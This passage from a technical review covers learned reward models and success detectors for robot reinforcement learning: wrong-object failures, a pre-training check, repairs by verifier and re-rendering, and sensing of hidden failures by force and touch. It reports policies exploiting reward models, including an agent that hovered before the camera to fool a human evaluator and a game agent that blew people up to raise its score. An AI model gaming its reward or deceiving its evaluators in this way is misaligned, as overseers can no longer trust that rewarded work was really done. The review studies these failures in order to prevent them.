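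| Other failure | 0.18 | 68.8% | 63.9% |

Successes score slightly higher than wrong-object failures, but both make up a larger share of attempts as the large low-scoring group shrinks. Having many easy negatives raises the AUROC, but it also lowers the mean score, so a near-miss can exceed the mean more easily.

Reinforcement learning also produces behaviour that the starting policy never showed, so reweighting old rollouts can only approximate its results. Luo and colleagues chose β to match the rise in reward that the Robometer runs achieved. The formula then predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2 points. Averaged over eight runs, they rose by 10.0 and 10.2 points. For some other rewards, the formula predicted about twice the gain in success that training produced, so it is more useful for predicting the direction of a change than its size.

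Strong optimisation can instead favour failures that score lower on average than successes, because the average of exp(r/β) then depends mainly on the highest rewards. Suppose successes and wrong-object failures start out equally common. Every success scores 0.7, while half the wrong-object failures score 0.95 and half score 0.3, for a mean of 0.625. Under weak optimisation, successes gain more. With 1/β = 20, however, wrong-object failures become about 74 times as common as successes.

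Something similar happened in a more restricted experiment, where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed sets of starting noise for its movements. In one run with Robometer's reward, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 rollouts and successes fell from 12 to 4. An engineer would notice this exploitation from the falling success rate, but not in the main experiments, where success kept rising.

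Stopping early would not have avoided the problem either. With the second starting policy, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points after 10 rounds, 2.0 after 20, 2.7 after 30 and 3.8 after 40. Success rose over the same rounds, so stopping earlier to limit these failures would also have meant less success.

### Predictions made before training

Luo and colleagues used the stacking task to test whether the rule could predict results. The starting policy tended to choose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy usually replaced stacking the target. The relevant comparison was therefore between the rewards for these two outcomes, excluding the many rollouts that stacked nothing.

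Robometer also gave higher scores to stacks made with a cube from the lower of two slots in the camera image, whichever cube that was. The slot affected the score more than whether the cube was the red target or the near-red decoy. The researchers recorded a prediction for each of three arrangements before training three policies on each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Mean reward, target stack | Mean reward, decoy stack | Predicted growth in decoy stacks | Decoy stacks before and after |
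|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target in the upper slot, near-red decoy | 0.55 | 0.67 | yes | 20% → 69% |
| Target in the lower slot, near-red decoy | 0.73 | 0.52 | no | 18% → 0% |
| Target in the upper slot, near-red or blue decoy | 0.67 | about 0.45 | no | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were correct. Decoy stacks disappeared in the first arrangement when the reward was based on the true outcome, so the arrangement was not inherently harder to learn.

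In the second arrangement, which only swaps the positions of the two cubes, success rose to 88%. Much of that success came because the target happened to be in the slot that Robometer favoured. An engineer who had tested only this arrangement could have concluded that Robometer recognised the red cube.

In the third arrangement, blue and near-red decoys appeared in equal numbers. The blue cube was an easy negative for Robometer, and stacking it from the lower slot scored 0.17, compared with 0.67 for the near-red one. The policy mostly chose the same position for both colours, so when it learned from the blue-decoy rollouts to use the upper slot, it stopped stacking the near-red decoy as well. Applying the rule to each colour separately would have wrongly predicted more near-red decoy stacks. To use the rule, an engineer therefore has to know which outcomes the policy can replace with others,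 and that may be hard to tell in a less tidy task.

### A check that needs only the starting policy

The rule gives a test that an engineer can run before any reinforcement learning:

1. Run the starting policy once on a set of test conditions.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score all the rollouts with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the rollouts they compete with.

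Luo and colleagues used 120 to 512 rollouts for this check, while a single training run used 5,040. Its predictions were correct in all nine of their studies with full policy training, and they made seven of them before training. The nine studies cover only two tasks, though, so they aren't nine independent confirmations.

The check was also much more informative than AUROC. In the restricted drawer experiments, the later change in wrong-object failures had a correlation of 0.80 with the relationship between an outcome's rate and the reward across the starting policy's rollouts, but only 0.10 with the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures.

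Step 2 is essential. The 424 failures in the drawer task had a mean reward of about 0.25, below the overall mean of 0.32. Without separate categories, an engineer using the rule would correctly predict that failures as a whole become rarer, but would miss the one kind that becomes more common. Someone therefore has to think of the category first, just as an operator has to think of a near-miss before staging it. Watching the highest-scoring failures is an easy way to find candidate categories.

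The check also misses any failure that doesn't occur in the sample. If the starting policy makes a certain mistake in 1% of rollouts, 120 rollouts have a 70% chance of including it, and 512 have a 99% chance. One example is still too few for a reliable average. The check can't detect a failure that the policy learns only during training, such as the odd arm pose in Singh's video.

For a connector or memory card, an engineer could replace the "wrong object" category with "seated halfway". The mathematics would be the same, but Luo and colleagues tested only wrong-object failures.

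### Repairing the reward with labels

If the check rejects a reward, one remedy is to use a verifier, which is a success classifier trained on labelled rollouts of the task. For the drawer task, Luo and colleagues fitted a logistic classifier to features from the policy's cameras, using 384 training rollouts, of which 91 were successes. Three-quarters of the rollouts came from policies in earlier training experiments. Some of those policies had been trained on a learned reward, so the negatives probably included many of the mistakes that such a reward encourages.

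The verifier gave the second starting policy's wrong-object failures a mean score of 0.05, below the overall mean of 0.12, so the rule predicted that they would not become more common. The table shows the changes after training from that policy, in percentage points.

| Reward | Training runs | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +8.4 | +3.8 |
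| Verifier | 6 | +15.8 | −1.2 |
| Robometer multiplied by the verifier | 5 | +15.5 | −0.6 |
| True completion, paid step by step | 3 | +13.3 | −1.6 |

The small verifier worked about as well as the true reward, and multiplying its output by Robometer's score didn't improve the results. This is good evidence that, on a single task, a modest number of labels from well-chosen rollouts can be more useful than a large general model. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hard negatives, because no run used a verifier trained on the same number of easier failures. The labels came from the simulator, but a person could assign 384 of them by watching videos.

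### Repairing the reward without labels

The other remedy uses the simulator to remove the evidence that misleads the reward model. After each rollout, a program goes back to the eight moments shown in the video frames and returns every object that the instruction does not name to its starting position. It then renders the images again and passes them to the unchanged Robometer. If the arm has pulled the upper drawer, the new images show the arm moving but the drawer still where it began, so the video no longer seems to show a completed task.

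On the drawer task, this lowered the mean reward for wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the mean for successes barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.61. The mean over all rollouts became 0.27, so the reward now passed the check. After three training runs, success had risen by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, nearly the same as with true completion. On the real arm, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on the original Robometer reward. In the stacking arrangement where decoy stacks had risen to 69%, they fell to zero, and success rose from 19% to 82%.

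Luo and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they rendered the images again without moving anything back. This still left 47 to 91 decoy stacks in 128 rollouts, so the repair depends on returning the objects to their places. In the second, they withheld the reward whenever an unnamed object had moved by more than a millimetre. This failed because the starting policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes, and training lowered successes from 88 to 25.

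Rendering again requires a simulator that can restore an earlier state, so it can't be used when training on a physical robot. It also corrects only one kind of error. It wouldn't help with a half-seated memory card, because the instruction names the card and the program would leave it where it was. The method could even do harm when the robot has to move something the instruction doesn't mention, such as a lid covering the target.

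As a third remedy, Luo and colleagues recommend that people who train reward models use hard negatives in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the scene. They never retrained Robometer or RoboReward, so they did not test this. Grislain and colleagues used a similar method, swaps between tasks of the same type, which reduced false positives on recorded videos. It is still unknown whether such negatives would keep wrong-object failures from increasing during policy training.

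### Which failures other reward models miss

The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) breaks down errors by cause for a much wider range of models. It tested 27 models and ways of querying them on 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. Policies controlled the robots, so the failures arose naturally.

One test used 34 failures. In some, the robot made the right motion without the intended effect, such as wiping a table but leaving the stain. In the others, it broke a condition of the task, for example by choosing the wrong object or destination. The researchers counted a failure as falsely credited if its final score reached the median for completed rollouts of the same task.

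| Model | Share of the 34 failures falsely credited |
|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | 3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6% |
| Robometer | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% |
| VLAC-Cut | 50% |
| TOPReward | 56% |
| VLAC-8B | 72% |

With so few failures, 3% is one video and 9% is three, so the order of the best models means little. The gap between them and the bottom three is much larger than chance would explain.

Robometer also did well when Liang and colleagues used it to select recordings. They ranked all the rollouts by final score and kept the top tenth, all of which had completed the task, compared with 47% expected in a random selection. Yet Robometer's reward nearly doubled wrong-object failures in the drawer task. Selecting recordings only requires that the highest scores go to good rollouts, and convincing wrong-object failures are rare in the collection, whereas a policy in training can make them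 common.

The survey also examined 1,702 moments at which a robot lost progress, and compared how often each model lowered its score at those moments with how often it did so in general. About half of these moments ended a failed attempt, 704 followed a drop or a failed release, and only 54 followed a placement at the wrong destination. General vision-language models lowered their scores 10 to 36 percentage points more often than usual after drops and failed releases, but at most 4 points more often after wrong placements. Robometer lowered its score 19 points more often than usual after wrong placements, but no specialised model did so for more than half of them.

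A model can recognise a dropped object as a setback from the video alone, but to recognise that a neat placement in the wrong basket is a failure, it must compare the basket with the instruction. Training on more videos of drops is unlikely to teach it to do that. VLAC-Cut, for example, was the best at detecting lost progress overall among the specialised models that saw one camera view, but it still gave false credit to half of the 34 failures.

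Reports on new success detectors often omit a breakdown of errors by type. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) describes an open model with 27 billion parameters that judges whether a robot has completed a task. On 268 rollouts from a robot type it had trained on, the model had an AUROC of 0.993 and a balanced accuracy of 95.2%. On 459 rollouts from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, these fell to 0.890 and 78.2%. The paper doesn't give a separate false-positive rate or group errors by type of failure, although the individual predictions are public.

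Balanced accuracy limits how high the false-positive rate can be. It equals 100% minus half the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates, so the two rates add up to 9.6% on the familiar robot and 43.6% on the unfamiliar ones. The false-positive rate could be anywhere from zero to those totals. On the unfamiliar robots it is probably well below 43.6%, because RoboJev tended to underestimate the chance of success there.

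An overall AUROC of 0.993 still allows a much lower AUROC on a rare category of failure, because the overall figure is an average across categories, weighted by their share of the failures. If a category makes up a share λ of the failures, its AUROC can be as low as 1 − 0.007/λ. A category with 5% of the failures must have an AUROC of at least 0.86, but one with 1% could have an AUROC of 0.3, and the model would then usually score those failures above real successes. Chen has not yet trained a policy on RoboJev's output and warns that a controller could exploit the model's errors.

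## What can near-miss images not fix?

Labels fixed the reward in the drawer task because the camera images showed which drawer had moved. Adding more negatives of the same kind does not help when a failure, such as a latch that has not caught or a screw that is not quite tight, leaves no visible trace. It also does not help when the images show everything but two features always appear together, because the classifier cannot learn from any failed rollout which feature matters.

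### When failure and success look the same

Suppose a robot screws caps onto bottles, and a loose cap looks exactly like a tight one. The training set has 200 images of tight caps labelled 1 and 200 of loose caps labelled 0. The network receives the same input for both, so the cross-entropy loss is lowest when it outputs the share of positives, 0.5, for every cap. Another 800 images of loose caps would lower the output to 200/1,200, or about 0.17, for tight caps as well as loose ones. No threshold on the output separates the two groups, and the reward is the same with or without the last turn, so it doesn't train the policy to make that turn.

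Fakhruldeen, Nambiar and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Behaviour Trees for Robotic Laboratory Task Automation*, describe a robot that caps vials in a chemistry laboratory. They left the camera out of the final check because even people could not tell from its images whether a cap was tight.

Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the definition of success. *Event2Reward* (2026) counts a memory card as inserted once it is fully seated, whether or not the retaining clips have engaged, and HIL-SERL uses a similar rule. The classifier then doesn't have to detect from camera images whether the clips have engaged, but the policy doesn't learn to lock the card in place either.

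A failure hidden from only one camera is easier to deal with. DeepMind (2020) described an agent that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to fool a human evaluator by hovering between the object and the camera. A second camera at the side would have exposed the trick if the evaluator had checked it.

Current models often fail to use the extra views they have. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 vision-language models on 2,197 recorded robot attempts from 14 sources. The best model had a balanced accuracy of 77% overall. On assembly tasks that depend on contact, none exceeded 60%, even with two outside views and one from the wrist. RoboReward scored 50% on these tasks, the same as guessing. In another task, some grapes appeared to be in the gripper from one camera, but two others showed them still on the table. The model received all three views and labeled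 the attempt a success.

Cropping the images to the part that decides the outcome raised the strongest model's score on the assembly tasks from 57% to only 59%. These results don't show how much of the difficulty comes from missing information and how much from models misreading what is visible. Navasardyan and colleagues did not test force or sound, although four of their sources had recorded one or the other.

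### Letting the robot test its own work

In *Training Robots to Evaluate Robots*, Huang, Hu and Jayaraman (2022) trained one robot policy to test whether another had succeeded by physically interacting with the result, much as a person pulls on a door to check whether it is locked. They call the testing policy an interactive reward function.

The person supplies physical examples of success, such as doors that really are locked, because the robot can't pull on a photograph. Training then has four steps:

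1. Train a classifier D and a first task policy with VICE, using ordinary observations of success.
2. Run this policy and keep the situations it leaves behind as failures.
3. Train the test policy, starting it sometimes from a real success and sometimes from one of these failures. It earns log D when it started from a success and log(1 − D) when it started from a failure, so it learns actions that make the two look different.
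4. Train the task policy again. At the end of each rollout the test policy acts, and the task policy receives D(before the test) + 1,000 × D(after the test).

Some failures are not visible in any image until the robot tests the result. An unlocked door looks locked until the robot pulls it and it swings open. An image of the open door is an easy negative, so the classifier can stay simple.

Huang and colleagues tried three tasks, each with a learned test for success. In the first, a simulated hand had to close a door and turn a latch on its far side, using a knob with four identical handles, so any view of the knob was compatible with four latch positions. Pulling the door identified success correctly in 99% of cases. In the second, a simulated arm had to stack three identical-looking blocks with the heaviest at the bottom. Poking the bottom block identified success correctly in 85% of cases.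 In the third, a real robot hand had to turn a valve until it locked, as a screw does when tight. Gently trying to unscrew the valve identified success correctly in 98% of cases.

| Source of reward | Locking the door | Stacking the blocks | Tightening the screw |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICE | 3% | 31% | 2% |
| Hand-programmed test | not tried | 61% | 85% |
| Learned test | 64% | 85% | 82% |
| Learned test, also used to decide when to retry | 96% | 88% | 99% |
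| True state | 71% | 96% | 87% |

VICE's 31% on the blocks is about chance, since a randomly chosen bottom block is the heaviest a third of the time. The inputs in the simulated tasks were the exact positions of everything visible, so a sharper camera would not have helped.

The fourth row also uses the test after training. The robot attempts the task, tests the result and continues if the test fails, for up to ten rounds. This helped most with the door, where the policy often turned the latch too far because it couldn't tell when to stop. A policy trained on the true state had the same problem, and giving it ten times as long lowered its success from 71% to 60%. When Huang and colleagues let that policy check the true state between attempts, it reached 98%.

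The method can need many physical examples, which makes it less practical. One tightened screw was enough because the robot couldn't undo it, and the latch task needed 110 locked doors. The block task needed about 7,000 stable towers, because a poke that reveals a bad tower can also topple a good one. A simulator can rebuild a tower instantly, but a person would have to stack each one by hand. The test is also unnecessary when the outcome is visible. On a task that only required closing the door, VICE succeeded in every trial and the interactive method in 99%.

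A learned test can also have false positives. An unlocked door jammed in its frame would also resist a pull, so a policy could in principle learn to jam the door. The researchers trained each test on failures from the first task policy, which may never have jammed anything. They report no policy doing this, but they did not look for it specifically.

Physical tests take robot time too. Duan, Hagelskjær and colleagues (2025), in *Towards High Precision*, checked whether a robot had inserted part of an injection device the right way up by measuring its height afterwards, which took about 5 seconds of a 45-second cycle. They used these measurements to label force recordings of the insertions. For each new insertion, a program found the 11 most similar recordings and accepted their label only if all 11 agreed. Otherwise, the robot measured the height. In a replay of 704 insertions, this method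 would have let the robot skip 43% of the measurements, and 97.7% of the insertions accepted from force alone were correct. A simple majority vote would have been right for only 83.6%.

### What force and touch add

Without a separate test, a sensor in the wrist or fingers can sometimes detect what the camera misses. When a snap-fit part clicks into place, it releases stored energy and briefly jolts the arm. Kumar, S and colleagues (2025) recorded about 500 insertions with several sensors in *A Coordinated Dual-Arm Framework for Delicate Snap-Fit Assemblies* and trained the same kind of network on each signal. The F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of clicks detected, was 0.88 for the robot's joint speeds, 0.87 for a force sensor along the direction of insertion, 0.72 for a contact microphone and 0.69 for touch pads. A network designed for joint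 speeds reached 0.98. Using joint speeds requires no extra hardware, but friction or heavy gearing can hide the jolt on some robots.

Force readings also have near-misses. *CoTacWAM* (2026) notes that a plug meets strong resistance both when it is fully seated and when it is stuck against the panel around the socket. Its detector therefore uses the history of force and motion leading up to the resistance. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents, which are AI systems that write programs, instead produced a check for pin insertion that combines visual alignment, gripper height and estimated force.

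The vial-capping robot is an example of why these detectors still need well-chosen failures. Fakhruldeen and colleagues trained one model on force and another on touch, each with 200 tight and 200 loose caps. Both were at least 98% accurate on test recordings. On the robot, the force model was 94% accurate, but the touch model was only 76% accurate because it classified caps with crossed or dirty threads as tight. The two models combined were correct in all 50 trials of the tightening step, but in 2 of 25 runs of the whole procedure, the robot still stopped before the vial was sealed.

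Touch can also supply a gradual reward. *TaRL* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict progress from how soft sensors on the robot's fingertips deform. In a gear-assembly rollout, a comparable visual reward stopped rising when the gripper reached the object, while the touch reward kept rising until the gear was in place. Adding the touch reward raised success from 34% to 56% on threading a nut in simulation and from 37% to 97% on picking up a real cube. On a real peg task, it raised the success rate by 45 percentage points for picking up the peg but by only 10 for inserting it.

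In all these experiments, the touch reward supplemented a separate task reward, which a person provided on the real arm. Wu and colleagues therefore show that the touch reward speeds up learning, but not that it could replace a success classifier or resist exploitation.

More sensors do not always help, so an engineer has to know which failure is hidden before choosing one. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) studied simulated peg insertions that the robot's own check had wrongly accepted. Joint speeds revealed 65% of these failures and a camera revealed 94%, while adding force data to the joint speeds made no measurable difference. The pegs had ended up away from the socket, where a camera could easily see them. In *MVR* (2026), a wrist camera improved the reward on some contact-heavy tasks, but average success over ten tasks was 51% with it and 54% without it.

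### Features that never come apart

The second limit arises even when the camera captures everything. Suppose a robot must plug a charger into a dock, and a lamp on the dock lights up whenever the plug makes contact. Every image of a success shows a seated plug and a lit lamp, and every image of a failure shows neither. A classifier could rely on the plug, the lamp or both and score every image correctly.

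Only an image of a failure with the lamp lit or a success with the lamp off would separate these rules. In the two-feature calculation with the arm and the mug, a single image that broke the link was enough to correct the rule, but here the robot never produces one, however many rollouts it collects. Even if a success with the lamp off did occur, a search for hard negatives would not find it, because hard negatives are failures.

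A comment on an online forum describes a small experiment with a toy computer game, not a robot task. The player has to guide little people off the right side of the screen, and a yellow score bar grows each time one escapes. A reward model trained on recordings of good play learned to respond mainly to the bar. The player can also blow people up, which makes a large yellow frowning face appear over the bar. The reward model gave this a high score, so the agent learned to blow everyone up. When the game's author added these high-scoring frames to the training set as negatives, the agent went back to saving people.

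The commenter then used edited frames to check what the reward model had learned. Its response to a growing bar with nobody saved was 0.578 before the negatives were added and 0.597 after. It hardly responded to a rescue with the bar frozen in either case. This pattern held for every number of negatives tried, up to 720. The model had learned from the negatives to reject the frowning face, but it still treated the bar as the sign of success.

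Constructed successes had a different effect. The commenter redrew as few as 40 frames of a rescue with the bar frozen and labelled them as positives. The model began to respond to such rescues on new levels, and its response to the bar alone fell from 0.516 to 0.191, although no bar-only frame had been labelled a failure. This matches the two-feature calculation's prediction for varied successes. Still, this is one person's brief account of one simple game, and it includes no results for an agent trained on the corrected reward.

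Robotics research provides more careful evidence for parts of the argument. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) trained reward models for simulated robots on preferences between pairs of rollouts. The models were accurate on held-out data, but policies trained on them did poorly, and more data of the same kind did not fix this. One model steadily rewarded the robot for moving in a direction that took it into and past a person's head.

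*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a real-robot test of a policy that learned to take a book from a shelf by pulling it sideways or upright, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, the sideways pull appeared more often with a white background, so the policy came to associate the two. During the test, the background was always white. Classifiers trained to separate failed from successful states seemed to link failure to the stacked book, which varied between rollouts, rather than to the constant background. These classifiers were used to select training demonstrations, not to supply a reward.

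Neither study compares extra negatives with constructed successes, and no robot study appears to have done so. The nearest result comes from SAFECAST, which predicts failures from a policy's internal signals. Navasardyan and colleagues report that such predictors lose accuracy when the clutter, lighting or objects are new, and that SAFECAST recovers some of that accuracy by training on scenes altered in these ways.

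### When a wrong rule is good enough

A common reply is that a reward only has to be right in the states the policy can reach. If the lamp lights exactly when the plug makes contact, a classifier that relies only on the lamp gives the correct reward in every rollout, and the policy learns to plug in the charger. *CIVIL* (2025) makes a similar argument about policies trained by imitation. If a cup always stands beside a bowl in training, a robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. This does no harm as long as the cup is still beside the bowl during deployment.

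Near-miss images don't help with failures that don't show in the image. For example, a policy can easily leave a bottle cap loose, and the classifier then gives the wrong reward.

The reply about the lamp depends on the policy never breaking the link between the lamp and the plug, but training encourages the policy to break it. In the game, the bar and the rescues always went together in the recordings of good play, but the agent soon found a yellow face that no recording contained. A robot might likewise learn to tilt its shiny gripper so that the lamp appears lit. Its rollouts would then include a failure in which the lamp appears lit but the plug is not inserted, and VICE or an active query can turn that failure into a negative.

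Successes with the lamp off are harder to recover. If the bulb burns out, the classifier rejects every finished job. RAQ would not request labels for these states because their scores are low, and VICE would label them as failures. A person who confirms successes, as in EvoHIL, could supply the missing positives.

Relying on the lamp is therefore reasonable when the robot trains at one dock, someone watches for new ways it might fool the classifier, and nobody uses the classifier afterwards. It is risky when the same classifier is used at other docks or to decide during everyday work whether the robot has finished, since a change of scene can make a fixed classifier useless, as it did in EvoHIL. The operator can easily fix the lamp problem by taping over the lamp while recording some of the successes, but must first notice that the lamp and the plug always go together.
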